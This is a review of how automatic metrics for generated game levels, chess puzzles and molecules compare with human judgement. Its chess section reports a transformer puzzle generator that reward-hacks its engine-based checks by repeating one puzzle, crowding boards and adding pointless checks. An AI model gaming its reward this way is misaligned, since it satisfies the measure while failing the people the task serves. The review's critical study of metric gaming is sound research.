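| Quality | Best single metric | Its correlation with ratings | Two people | Same person twice | Ceiling for a noise-free metric |
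|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Number of enemies | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Enjoyment | Number of enemies | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Looks | Presence or position of power-ups | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The metrics predicted difficulty best and looks worst, and people also agreed with each other most about difficulty and least about looks. Summerville and colleagues treat the correlation between two people as an upper bound, and conclude that their best metrics come close to it for difficulty and enjoyment. That conclusion is too generous, because a count of enemies contains no noise and so can match one person's ratings better than another person's ratings do. As a share of the ceiling in the last column, the number of enemies reaches about 80% for difficulty but only 63% for enjoyment, and the best metric for looks reaches 37%. These percentages are rough because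 they rest on two volunteers, who may have been more or less careful than the other raters.

The number of enemies also correlated more strongly with difficulty than leniency did, at 0.53, even though leniency also takes account of gaps, cannons and power-ups. Summerville and colleagues suspect that this is because the Notch generator may make levels harder mainly by adding enemies. The enemy count would be a worse measure of difficulty for a generator that relied on wide jumps.

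Leniency still agreed with players far better here than in 2015, probably because these levels were meant to differ in difficulty and the earlier ones were not. The two studies are therefore compatible, since counting dangerous objects can separate one generator's easy levels from its hard ones yet fail to show which of two generators makes harder levels.

People gave slightly higher ratings for looks to levels that the new symmetry metric scored as less symmetrical (a correlation of 0.19). The metric partly reflects how many objects a level contains. Its formula tends to score levels with more objects as less symmetrical, and people disliked the look of nearly empty levels. In an earlier study that compared maps containing the same objects, people found symmetrical maps pleasing.

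Summerville and colleagues also combined the few most useful metrics in a linear regression, which predicts a rating as a weighted sum. On the seven-point scale, its average error was 0.66 for difficulty, 0.71 for looks and 0.68 for enjoyment. A neural network from 2016, which was trained on ratings of the same levels but had to find its own features, had larger errors of 0.92, 1.13 and 1.04.

The three errors are surprisingly similar given how much the correlations differ. An average error depends on how widely the ratings are spread. When they are close together, a program that gave every level the same middling score could have a small error without distinguishing good levels from bad. The regression's error of 0.71 for looks is therefore weak evidence that it can identify which levels look good.

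Some of the worst prediction errors show what the counts leave out. A related model built from the same metrics predicted the lowest possible difficulty for a level where two piranha plants emerge from pipes, but a player who died there rated it 6 out of 7. The model predicted that another level, with a dense cluster of enemies, would be very hard, but one player found a clear path over them and rated it 2. The ratings contain mistakes too. Two obviously easy levels received a 7 for difficulty, probably from players who had the scale backwards.

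Summerville and colleagues wanted metrics that could guide a generator. The number of enemies is a risky guide to enjoyment, however, because no level that people rated had more than 15. A generator rewarded for the number of enemies would keep adding them beyond that, and the data provide no evidence that players would enjoy those levels.

### The same metrics in other games

Linearity and leniency are now used well beyond Mario, often with new formulas. *The Right Variety* (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023) describes a version of linearity that counts the paths between doors and a version of leniency that subtracts the number of enemies from the number of rewards. The new formulas usually suit the game in question, but testing one formula against players' judgements does not provide evidence for another formula with the same name.

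Hervé and Salge (*Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, 2021) tested how well such metrics transfer to Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. An annual competition invites programs that build whole villages in the game. Judges walk through the villages and score them from 0 to 10 on how well they suit the terrain, how useful they are, how well they suggest a story and how they look. Hervé and Salge ran ten of the competing programs on 20 sites each and compared the average metrics with the judges' average scores.

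Density correlated with the overall score at −0.24, and linearity at −0.19 or 0.15, depending on the direction of measurement. Simple counts again did better. The share of added blocks that have a function, such as beds and chests, correlated at 0.84 with the overall score and 0.85 with usefulness. The number of different block types correlated at 0.81 with the storytelling score. No metric was significantly related to looks or to how well the village suited the terrain.

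These correlations are based on only ten programs, so their size is very uncertain. Hervé and Salge also checked about 70 correlations. Five met their significance threshold of 0.01, whereas chance alone would produce 0.7 on average, so at least some of the relationships are probably real. They do not recommend maximising any of the metrics. For example, the share of blocks that give off light correlated at 0.77 with the overall score, but putting as many lights as possible in a village would not make it good.

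*Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* reports that research has found "few and only weak correlations" between metrics and player experience (2025). "Few" is fair, but the correlations for enemy counts and functional blocks were strong, at least in the games where researchers tested them.

### Which levels look alike

Copying and self-similarity scores based on tile matching assume that people see two levels as alike when their tiles match. In *Not All the Same*, Berns, Volz and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with a triplet task, in which participants saw three levels and chose which of two was more similar to the third. Each of the 456 participants answered 100 of these questions, about boards from the puzzle game Candy Crush Saga and dungeon rooms from The Legend of Zelda. They saw some levels as screenshots and others as patterns of plain coloured tiles.

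Each answer shows only which of two levels a participant found more similar to a third. To estimate how similar each pair of levels was, a program placed the levels as points in a four-dimensional space so that the distances fitted the answers as well as possible. For example, if most people chose B over C as more similar to A, the program favoured positions with B nearer to A. Berns and colleagues then compared the similarities in this space with those from 12 versions of seven metrics. They also checked how often each metric matched each participant's choices.

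Two neural networks for images, DreamSim and CLIP, came closest to people's judgements overall. DreamSim was trained on human judgements of similarity between other kinds of pictures, and CLIP was trained on captioned images from the internet. Tile frequencies came third. This much simpler metric compares how common each type of tile is in two levels, regardless of position. Tile matching did almost as well as tile frequencies on Zelda rooms but worse on Candy Crush boards, where it tied with compression distance. The rooms all have the same size and outer walls, so they differ in what is inside, while the boards vary widely in shape.

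The two tests didn't always agree. A metric that compares how often each two-by-two block of tiles occurs gave poor estimates of similarity, but it matched participants' choices on Zelda colour patterns better than CLIP did. This is probably because the metric puts pairs roughly in the right order but on the wrong scale, the fault that Lyu and Thompson found in LLM judges. Such a metric could show which of two levels is closer to the source, but a score of 60% would not mean that people see the levels as 60% alike.

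The study reasonably supports tile matching as a measure of how alike two Zelda rooms look. It did not include Mario, where large areas of matching sky can inflate the score. A developer who cares about appearance could compare screenshots with an image network instead, or add a comparison of tile frequencies, which takes little computation. Comparing frequencies would reveal the shifted copy that tile matching misses, because the copy contains the same tiles in different places. But a completely rearranged level would also score as identical to the original.

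The study is less informative about near-copies, which matter most for a plagiarism score. Berns and colleagues used CLIP to choose levels that were as different from each other as possible, and this may also have affected CLIP's result. They didn't ask when people would call a level a copy, or how varied a whole set appears. Agreement between participants was low to moderate, and everyone judged the levels by sight alone.

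### Player studies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent player studies compare generators without testing a metric, and they tend to be too small to detect anything but large differences. In *All Stories Are One Story* (2025), 16 people rated levels built around an emotional storyline, and in *Comparative Analysis of Procedural Planet Generators* (2025), 15 people rated four kinds of generated planet.

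*Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic playability check with people's impressions of generated levels for Lode Runner, a 1983 game in which the player climbs ladders, digs through bricks and collects gold. The researchers showed 18 people pictures of two levels at a time and asked which looked more playable. The Wave Function Collapse algorithm made tidy levels, but fewer than 2% passed the check. A generator trained by trial and error to make playable levels produced messier ones, of which 15% passed. People did not judge the trained generator's levels to be more playable.

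Bhaumik and colleagues suggest that the mess put people off. But about 85% of the second generator's levels also failed the check, so there may have been little difference to see. The check is doubtful too, because it tests whether the player can reach all the gold without digging, which is central to the game. Only 22.67% of the original Lode Runner levels pass. Some levels that failed could therefore be playable, and the study cannot show whether people's judgements or the program's check was more accurate.

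Records of real play offer a much larger human reference. In Super Mario Maker 2, players build levels and must finish each one themselves before they can upload it. Furia and Mocci (2025) analysed 26.6 million of these uploaded levels in *What Makes a Level Hard in Super Mario Maker 2?* The median success rate was only 25%, and in a quarter of the levels it was 10% or lower, so a level that a human has shown to be playable can still have almost any degree of difficulty.

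The success rate is itself a proxy for difficulty, and Furia and Mocci point out that it depends on who chooses to play. The median level had 21 players. Furia and Mocci related the success rate to features such as a level's visual style and popularity, not to metrics of its layout. Comparing the success rate with leniency or the number of enemies would be a far larger test than the 2015 and 2017 tests.

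Some researchers still name a formula after the experience it is supposed to predict. *Word2Minecraft* (2025) measures the "enjoyment" of a level by the share of tiles that the player can't walk on and the average length of the shortest paths to its objectives. As the researchers expected, an evolutionary algorithm scored higher than two language models because it was designed to maximise path length. This result does not show that players would enjoy the algorithm's levels more.

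Language models can now write whole games, and automatic judges of these games have been compared with people more carefully. *GameAnything* (2026) compared an automatic evaluator with two human annotators on 40 games made by six models. The evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the annotators' scores, and both ranked the models in the same order. However, the annotators used the same scoring rules and the same evidence from play as the evaluator, so the result shows that the evaluator applies the rules much as people do, but not that the rules capture what players enjoy.

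Automatic scores again seem to match human scores better on matters of fact than on matters of taste. *Spec2Game* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.779 between the two for whether a game did what its specification required, and 0.564 for its visual quality and responses to the player. The second figure may be lower partly because the human and automatic scores were based on somewhat different questions.

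*AAAWorld* (2026) comes closer to ordinary play because its human raters play each game before judging it. A program trained to review the games gave scores that differed from theirs by about seven to eight points on average. Player feedback was a better guide than automatic reports for improving games over several rounds, both for removing obstacles to play and for the overall experience.

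## Chess puzzles: engine checks used as training rewards

In a chess puzzle, the solver sees a position and has to find the one move that wins or, in some cases, saves a draw. A program can check that only one move works, just as it can check the formal requirements of game levels. Players also want the move to surprise them, which is much harder to check.

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, measured both properties with chess engines, programs that search possible moves and estimate who is winning. They then trained a generator to score well on these measures. This is a severe test of a proxy metric, because if puzzles can score well without being good, the generator is likely to produce them.

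### The uniqueness test

Stockfish, a strong free engine, rates each move in hundredths of a pawn. A rating of 300 means that the player who makes the move will be better off by the equivalent of three pawns. The uniqueness test converts this rating, c, into a winning chance, w. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, rebuilt the test for a later project and give the formula as:

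w = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1

The result, w, runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A position passes if w for the best move exceeds w for the second-best move by at least 0.5. If the second-best move leaves the game level, the best move must give an advantage of about three pawns or more. The scale flattens towards its ends, so a position fails if its best move gives an advantage of ten pawns (w = 0.95) and its second-best gives five (w = 0.73), which is sensible because both moves win easily.

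The program then plays the best move and the opponent's best reply, and repeats the test on the new position. If the solution ends in checkmate within 15 moves, there must be no other route to checkmate at any stage. In other puzzles, only the first move has to be unique.

The test accepted 95% of a million puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website, and 4% of positions from ordinary games. These results are weaker evidence than they seem because Lichess finds its puzzles by running nearly the same test, with a stricter threshold of 0.7, on games played on the site.

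### Measuring surprise by search depth

To measure how counter-intuitive a solution is, Feng and colleagues treat a shallow search as a stand-in for a player's first impression and a deep search as the truth. An engine searches one step ahead, then two, and so on, and the program records the depth at which it first picks the move that it will finally settle on. A small penalty applies if the move captures something, since captures are among the first moves a player considers. In the version that Selkee and colleagues spell out, the score is:

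score = 0.8 × (depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of captured piece / 9)

A position counts as counter-intuitive if its score is above 0.1. A move that captures nothing meets this threshold if the engine has to search to a depth of at least 7 to find it. For a move that captures a queen, which is worth 9 points, the depth must be at least 13.

Feng and colleagues chose the ingredients and weights by fitting the score to 84 positions that they had labelled by hand, 39 as counter-intuitive and 45 as not. They drew these from chess books, Lichess and early output of their own generator, and kept another 41 positions for testing. They measured success by average precision. To calculate it, a program ranks the positions by score. For each counter-intuitive position, it computes what share of the positions from the top of the ranking down to that one are counter-intuitive, and then it averages these shares.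 If the counter-intuitive positions rank first, second and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92.

| Ingredients of the score | 84 fitting positions | 41 test positions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness alone | 0.477 | 0.379 |
| Basic features, such as captures and checks | 0.662 | 0.549 |
| The same, plus changes during Stockfish's search | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| The same, plus changes during AlphaZero's search | 0.748 | 0.736 |

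AlphaZero, a second engine, learned chess by playing against itself. Feng and colleagues used the version of the score in the third row. Nearly all of that version's success comes from the search depth, which alone reaches 0.74 on the test positions.

The contrast between 0.74 and 0.38 exaggerates how much the score achieves. Since 21 of the 41 test positions are counter-intuitive, a random ranking would average about 0.55. Uniqueness alone did worse than random, perhaps because many of the dull examples had unique solutions and some of the book examples did not. The figure of 0.74 is also biased upwards because Feng and colleagues chose this version for its result on the test set, though the bias is probably small because they had so few versions to choose from.

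The source of the test positions may be a bigger problem. In the paper's list, the counter-intuitive positions all have move number 1, as is usual for positions copied from book diagrams. The others have move numbers from 15 to 81, like positions from games or from the generator. The test may therefore partly show that engines need longer for composed problems than for game-like positions. The fitting positions are more mixed in this respect.

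Lichess, a much larger source of human judgements, gives each puzzle a difficulty rating based on who solves it and a popularity score based on players' votes. Over roughly 36,000 puzzles, the counter-intuitiveness score correlated somewhat with difficulty (Pearson's r = 0.34) but hardly at all with popularity (r = 0.02). Feng and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that a computed beauty score for chess problems did not rise with the time an engine took to solve them.

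### Distances between puzzles

Feng and colleagues measured originality and variety with two edit distances. Board distance compares the text records of two positions and is roughly the number of pieces that would have to change to turn one into the other. Solution distance compares the best lines of play from the two positions, adjusted for length in the same way as the comparison of an agent's actions in two game levels.

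They measured each position's distance to its nearest neighbour, which is stricter than averaging over all pairs because a single near-copy produces a low value. Puzzles from their first generator were on average 9.0 changes away from the nearest Lichess puzzle. Longer training raised that generator's scores for uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness but lowered its distances, probably because it was reproducing more of its training data, and a perfect copy of a good puzzle passes both quality checks.

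The solution distance is hard to interpret. The stated formula cannot give a value above 1, but the paper reports averages as high as 1.118, so the program must have calculated something slightly different. Selkee and colleagues tried to match its results but could not.

### What the rewards produced

The generator was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and wrote positions one symbol at a time. After it was trained on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles, 99% of the positions it produced were legal and 23% had a unique solution, but only 0.22% had a unique solution and were also counter-intuitive.

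Feng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the generator's output and adjusts the generator to make high-scoring output more likely. A position scored 1 point if it passed both checks, 0 if it was legal but failed either one, and −2 if it was illegal. They also added a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the generator's choices are, to encourage variety.

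Within several hundred training steps, the average reward approached 1, meaning that almost every position qualified. But the generator achieved this by producing the same puzzle repeatedly. Neither check could detect this reward hacking, because each was applied to one position at a time. Later in the same training runs, the output degenerated into illegal boards, including one with two white kings.

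A larger entropy bonus prevented the repetition but led the generator to fill the board with dense clusters of pieces. This made its output unpredictable without improving the puzzles, and the average reward never rose above 0.

Feng and colleagues next withheld the reward from positions that were too predictable or too close to earlier ones in board distance. Training became stable, but the generator now repeated the same idea with different pieces around it. In their example, the boards differ but the solution is always a queen sacrifice on the same square followed by checkmate with a knight. A player who had solved one of these puzzles would have little trouble with the next. The board-distance filter failed in the same way as the quality checks, because the generator could satisfy it by changing pieces irrelevant to the solution.

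The generator also added pieces that rarely appear in a normal game, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. Such positions can be legal, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, but players tend to find them unnatural. Without a rule against these extra pieces, the share of positions containing them rose above 30%.

Other positions were hard for an engine without being interesting to a person. If the losing side can give a series of pointless checks, the engine has to search through all of them before it reaches the main idea of the puzzle, which raises the depth score. Crowded boards have a similar effect because they offer more moves to examine. The score was meant to find moves that look wrong at first sight, but it also rewards anything that slows the search.

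### The filters and limits that helped

The final system rewarded a puzzle only if it passed several further tests. Its board distance from other qualifying puzzles, both in the same batch and in a sample of up to 2,000 earlier ones, had to be at least 6, and its first move had to differ from theirs. Its entropy also had to be above a fixed level. Unlike the bonus, this threshold gives no reward for additional entropy, so it does not push the generator toward ever stranger boards.

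To keep the positions realistic, Feng and colleagues gave no reward to any board with more pieces of one kind than a game starts with, which cut the share of such boards to about 5%. They also penalised the generator for moving far from the probabilities it had learned from Lichess, and mixed in some of 100,000 Lichess puzzles that passed the two quality checks.

With these measures in place, training stayed stable for about 5,000 steps. The filters alone would not have been enough. When Feng and colleagues applied them to a generator that had stopped learning, the rate at which it produced new puzzles gradually fell to nearly zero. Continued training kept moving the generator away from puzzles it had already produced.

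None of the filters directly addresses pointless checks. When Feng and colleagues later ranked about 4 million generated positions by score, the top ones still included puzzles with pointless checks, along with very long checkmates and puzzles that needed only brute calculation. Some of them went into a separate collection of positions difficult for engines.

The checks also narrowed the range of puzzles. Three classic checkmate patterns disappeared from the trained generator's output. Feng and colleagues traced this to the Lichess data, where no example of these patterns scored above the 0.1 threshold. A player might still enjoy puzzles with these patterns, but the generator could get no reward for making them.

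### The rise from 0.22% to 2.5%

After this training, 2.5% of the generator's positions passed both quality checks, compared with 0.22% before and 2.1% of Lichess puzzles. Almost all the improvement came from counter-intuitiveness, while the share of positions with a unique solution stayed at around 20%. The share of these that also passed the counter-intuitiveness check therefore rose from about 1% to about 12%, compared with about 2% for Lichess puzzles.

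After training, a developer can find a qualifying puzzle in about 40 attempts instead of 450. But this figure comes from the same checks that served as the reward, so it shows that the training worked. Only people's ratings could show whether the puzzles had improved.

### Eight players and forty puzzles

Feng and colleagues recruited eight strong players, with Lichess ratings from 2000 to 2400, and showed them ten puzzles from each of four sources in random order. The players rated each puzzle from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect) on five qualities.

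| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Booklet, chosen by people | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Trained generator, chosen automatically | 2.28 | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Lichess | 2.53 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the training. For each row, a program took a million positions, kept those with the required themes, such as a sacrifice, and picked the ones with the highest counter-intuitiveness scores. The generator's puzzles got clearly higher ratings for creativity and fun, so the training improved something players value. They also got the lowest ratings for realism, despite the limits on extra pieces. According to the paper's text, they rated higher than the Lichess puzzles on realism, but its table shows the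 reverse.

Experts rated the puzzles in the paper's booklet of generated puzzles as more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than book puzzles. To make the booklet, the researchers pooled the output of several methods, sorted it by theme and score, and had experienced players pick a few of the top 50 puzzles for each theme. The puzzles that a program picked scored below the book puzzles on all three qualities, so the higher ratings that the abstract reports for the generated puzzles apply only to the booklet.

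Even the booklet's 0.09-point lead on creativity is uncertain, because the spread of the ratings suggests a likely error of about 0.15. Its 0.34-point lead on fun is more convincing. By the same estimate, the automatic puzzles' 0.29-point deficit on creativity could also be partly chance.

The writers of chess books also select their puzzles, so human selection does not make the comparison with books unfair. The result supports using the checks to reduce millions of positions to a short list from which people make the final choice, but it doesn't show that the checks could make that choice alone. When players at Google reviewed the 4 million positions ranked by score, before anyone had sorted them by theme, they liked many of the top ones but found them less creative than puzzles in chess books.

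Automatic theme detection helped with the sorting but made mistakes. A detector for attacking retreats, in which a piece moves backwards to prepare an attack, flagged a rook that moved back only to prevent checkmate. Feng and colleagues corrected this error and a similar one but could not find a rule for deciding whether the retreat was the main point of the puzzle.

A more basic limitation of the study is that all 40 puzzles had already passed the uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness checks. It can therefore show that some puzzles pass without being very good. The Lichess puzzles had some of the highest scores for their themes in a sample of a million, and players still gave them only 1.49 out of 3 for fun. But the study cannot show how many good puzzles the checks reject. There must be some, since Feng and colleagues left out several book examples after Stockfish's analysis showed that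 they did not have unique solutions or did not show the intended theme. The players therefore never rated these examples.

A better design would include puzzles that failed each check, without telling the players which ones they were. If the players liked many of the puzzles that scored below the counter-intuitiveness threshold of 0.1, the threshold would be excluding good puzzles. The design would also test whether the score predicts ratings within a single source. The paper compares only the averages of four sources, which could agree even if the score did not predict ratings within any one of them.

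### Three expert reviewers

The same research group also sent the booklet to three well-known authors on chess: Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewers chose their favourites and explained why they liked them.

All three reviewers admired one puzzle, in which White leaves both rooks open to capture and then makes a quiet queen move to the far corner of the board. Avni's published selection includes three other puzzles, Levitt's two and Sadler's three, with no overlap among them. Veeriah and colleagues report that the three rarely agreed on which puzzles were best. The selections alone are weak evidence of this, because short lists drawn from a booklet of several dozen puzzles would seldom overlap even if the reviewers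 had similar tastes. The reviewers' comments suggest why they disagreed. Sadler wants positions that could have arisen from sensible play and loses interest if pieces are obviously misplaced. Levitt gives more weight to paradox, depth and the geometry of the moves. Avni looks for a surprising first move and a solution that is neither obvious nor frustrating to find.

No single score could match all three. An average of many players' ratings would be a steadier target, but a generator trained on it might avoid puzzles that one kind of player loves and another dislikes.

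The reviewers were positive, though they found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic and the collection less deep than traditional compositions. Levitt thought the endgame puzzles were not yet good enough to win prizes. The reviewers were not entirely independent, because books by Avni and Levitt had supplied many of the themes and some of the labelled positions behind the score. Their approval may partly reflect the same idea of a good puzzle that shaped the score.

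### The 2026 follow-up

In September 2026, Selkee and colleagues published a generator that lets players request a theme, such as a sacrifice or a rook endgame. It is a masked diffusion model, which starts with a blank record of the board and fills in the symbols in any order, so a player can also fix some of the pieces, or the winning move, and have the model complete the rest.

They trained it with rewards in two separate runs. The distances in this table are between each puzzle and the most similar other puzzle from the same source. A qualifying puzzle passes both the uniqueness check and the counter-intuitiveness check.

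| Source | Unique | Unique and on theme | Qualifying | Board distance | Solution distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 43.7% | 22.4% | 0.41% | 11.7 | 0.81 |
| Run 1 | 38.0% | 16.4% | 0.85% | 15.2 | 0.76 |
| Run 2 | 66.2% | 42.3% | 0.23% | 12.1 | 0.88 |
| Lichess puzzles | 95.1% | 74.7% | 2.22% | 11.8 | 0.95 |

Run 1 doubled the rate of qualifying puzzles but made the solutions more alike. It later collapsed, so the table shows an earlier version of the model. Selkee and colleagues found this version less usable because its puzzles lacked variety, even though it had by far the highest board distance, well above that of real Lichess puzzles. They attribute the high board distance to a large entropy bonus. A developer who measured variety by board distance alone would therefore have chosen Run 1.

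In run 2, they fixed part of the winning move at random before the model filled in the board. This forced the model to build puzzles around different solutions and prevented the collapse. The model became much better at producing unique puzzles on the requested theme, but the rate of qualifying puzzles fell by almost half.

The reward formulas help explain the difference. In run 1, a puzzle that met the other requirements earned ten times its counter-intuitiveness score, so an obvious puzzle earned almost nothing. In run 2, such a puzzle earned 1 point plus twenty times the score. By the end of that run, the average score of unique, on-theme puzzles was a little above 0.0085, which gives a reward of about 1.17. Most of that came from the fixed point, which the model could earn with puzzles that were correct but unsurprising. The runs differed in other ways, including how the researchers chose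 the themes, so the formula may not be the only cause.

The average counter-intuitiveness score rose slightly during run 2, but the share of unique puzzles above the 0.1 threshold fell from 0.93% to 0.36%. Selkee and colleagues suggest that the scores became more concentrated. Whether the training made the puzzles more or less surprising therefore depends on which figure a developer uses.

Run 2 may well be the better generator for someone who wants to practise a particular tactic. A simple checkmate in one move almost never counts as counter-intuitive, but it is useful to a beginner. Selkee and colleagues report no human ratings, however, so it is unknown whether players would prefer run 2's puzzles to those from run 1 or the earlier system.

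## Molecules and crystals: validity, uniqueness and novelty

Chemists may need weeks to make and test a new molecule, so developers of molecule generators depend heavily on automatic measures. Most papers report the same three percentages as a stand-in for a chemist's opinion on whether a generator's output is worth pursuing. Validity is the share of outputs that obey basic chemical rules. Uniqueness is the share that are not repeats, a simple measure of variety. Novelty is the share that do not occur in the training data, a simple measure of originality.

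### What a validity check tests

Many generators write molecules in SMILES, a text notation that uses letters for atoms and leaves out most hydrogens. Ethanol, for example, is "CCO". To check validity, a program such as the chemistry toolkit RDKit first tries to read the string. "C1CC" fails because the digit opens a ring that never closes. The program then checks each atom's valence, the number of bonds it can form. Carbon can form four, so a string that attaches five neighbours to one carbon atom fails.

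This is a weaker test than a solver's check of a game level, because correct valence does not prove that a molecule is stable. A chain of six oxygen atoms, "OOOOOO", passes even though it would quickly fall apart. The check also doesn't test whether anyone could make the molecule or whether it would be useful.

Papers disagree about whether an output made of several unconnected pieces is valid. *Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation* (Pölsterl and Wachinger, 2019) counts it as invalid, while *Zatom-2* (Cretu, Abrudan and colleagues, 2026) checks only the largest piece. In the 2019 paper's tests, the generator NeVAE always got the valence right, but 88.2% of its outputs were in pieces, so its validity would be about 12% by the first rule and close to 100% by the second.

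High validity can also come from a filter rather than the model. In *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated polymers with DiGress, a model whose software applies chemical rules when it converts the output into molecules. The output was 98% valid with these rules and 25% valid without them. Graph GA, another method in the comparison, discards invalid molecules as it searches, so it always scores 100%. This doesn't matter to a chemist who only wants valid molecules, but it means the score shows little about what a model has learned.

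### The effect of the denominator

Each of the three percentages usually has a different denominator. Reidenbach, Livne and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Small Molecule Generation Using Mutual Information Machine*, give the formulas as:

validity = valid molecules / all samples

uniqueness = distinct valid molecules / valid molecules

novelty = new distinct molecules / distinct valid molecules

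Suppose a generator produces 1,000 samples, of which 200 are valid. Those 200 include 180 distinct molecules, 175 of which are not in the training data.

| Molecules | Number | Standard percentage | Share of all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 200 | 20% (validity) | 20% |
| Valid and distinct | 180 | 90% (uniqueness) | 18% |
| Valid, distinct and new | 175 | 97% (novelty) | 17.5% |

The generator's novelty is 97%, but only 17.5% of its samples are valid, unique and novel, and the rest are useless. The 17.5% is the product of the three standard percentages, so a reader can calculate it if a paper reports all three in this form.

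Reidenbach and colleagues call the denominator of novelty a design flaw and propose "effective novelty", which divides by all samples. Their generators alter a known molecule, so they also require each result to differ from its starting molecule. Using effective novelty changes the ranking of the models they tested. CDDD, an older model, had the highest novelty, at 99.4%, but an effective novelty of only 82.2%, mainly because 15.5% of its samples were invalid. Their own model, MolMIM, had a novelty of 95.5% and an effective novelty of 94.2%.

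Even this comparison gives CDDD an advantage. The researchers checked each model's output against its own training data, and MolMIM's training set was about ten times larger. A molecule is more likely to appear in a larger training set, so the same output can count as novel for CDDD but not for MolMIM.

### Two generators that learn nothing

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) showed that a trivial program, AddCarbon, can get almost perfect scores on all three measures. AddCarbon takes a molecule from the training data and inserts a single "C" at a random point in its SMILES string. It keeps the result if it is valid and not in the training data, and otherwise tries again. For example, inserting a "C" into "CCO" (ethanol) can give "CCCO" (propanol).

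AddCarbon's rule for keeping molecules guarantees 100% validity and 100% novelty. Uniqueness is also close to 100%, because a large training set has a huge number of places to add a carbon atom. A chemist would see a list of known molecules with small alterations. Some might be interesting, since one extra carbon can change a drug's effect considerably, but AddCarbon does not identify which.

Pölsterl and Wachinger tested a different baseline that chose atoms and bonds at random, subject only to valence rules. Its uniqueness was 60.9%, the third highest in the comparison, and its novelty exceeded that of two trained models, MolGAN and GrammarVAE. Its validity was low because many of its molecules consisted of disconnected pieces, but NeVAE had the same problem. The researchers concluded that the three measures could not clearly separate random output from that of trained models.

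They then compared the generated molecules with real ones on ten properties, such as weight and the number of places where a molecule can accept a hydrogen bond. For each property they calculated the 1-Wasserstein distance, d, which is the average amount the values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. They measured d in standard deviations and averaged e^(−d) over the ten properties. A perfect match scores 1, and a generator for which d was one standard deviation on every property would score 0.37. The random generator scored 0.350 and NeVAE 0.457, so the metric separates them, but NeVAE was not much better than the random generator.

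Comparing properties would not expose AddCarbon, however, because one more carbon atom barely changes a drug-sized molecule's weight or most of its other properties. Renz and colleagues found that AddCarbon also did well on a test of this kind. A developer needs both baselines, since a measure that detects random molecules can miss near-copies.

### When high novelty is a warning

On QM9, a popular dataset, high novelty can be a sign of failure. QM9 contains about 134,000 molecules with up to nine atoms, not counting hydrogen. As Franke, Schmid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative Molecular Morphing for Flexible-Size Design via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, it is a filtered part of a larger collection built by enumerating possible molecules by computer. Hoogeboom, Garcia Satorras and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Diffusion for Molecule Generation in 3D*, repeat an argument by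 Vignac and Frossard: if QM9 lists every molecule that meets certain rules, a generated molecule that is missing from it must break at least one of them, so the generator has not fully learned what the data have in common.

A generator that had learned the rules perfectly and drew evenly from the whole list would still have a novelty above zero, because researchers hold back part of the dataset for testing. Pölsterl and Wachinger trained on 80% of their QM9 molecules, so such a generator would have a novelty of about 20%. A score far above that means that many of a generator's molecules are not on the list. In their comparison, CGVAE had high novelty because it made molecules larger than those in the data.

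Uniqueness on QM9 has a similar limit. A random draw of 10,000 from its 134,000 molecules, with repeats allowed, would contain about 96% distinct molecules on average. In the comparison by Franke and colleagues, two generators with a uniqueness of 94.9% and 95.4% were therefore about as varied as the data allow. A third, EQGAT-diff, scored 100%, which is more than a perfect imitation of QM9 would achieve. Unless that score came from a smaller sample or a different way of counting repeats, EQGAT-diff was producing molecules outside QM9.

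The argument applies only to datasets that list everything of their kind. Pölsterl and Wachinger put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10³³, and datasets contain a tiny fraction of them, so a good generator should almost always produce something new. Breaking one of QM9's rules also doesn't make a molecule bad. Some of the rules were rough tests of plausibility, and a chemist might want a molecule that those rules excluded.

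### Physical checks

Recent papers on generators that place atoms in three dimensions often also use PoseBusters, a set of tests that Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2024) developed for programs that predict how a drug fits into a protein. The tests check that bond lengths and angles are realistic, rings that should be flat are flat, atoms are not too close together, and the molecule's internal energy is plausible.

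Cretu and colleagues report these results for GEOM-Drugs, a dataset of drug-like molecules:

| Generator | Valid | Valid molecules that pass PoseBusters | All samples that are valid and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQGAT-diff | 94.6% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| SemlaFlow | 93.9% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| TABASCO | 97.6% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| Zatom-1 | 93.6% | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| Zatom-2 | 96.9% | 91.5% | 88.6% |

EQGAT-diff and SemlaFlow have almost the same validity, but only one of them usually produces realistic shapes. Rankings also depend on the denominator. Zatom-1 is the best of the five when the score is divided by valid molecules only, and third when it is divided by all samples. Franke and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by dividing by all attempts and counting a molecule that the software cannot read as a failure. Their generator, Morph, passed every check in 88.3% of attempts.

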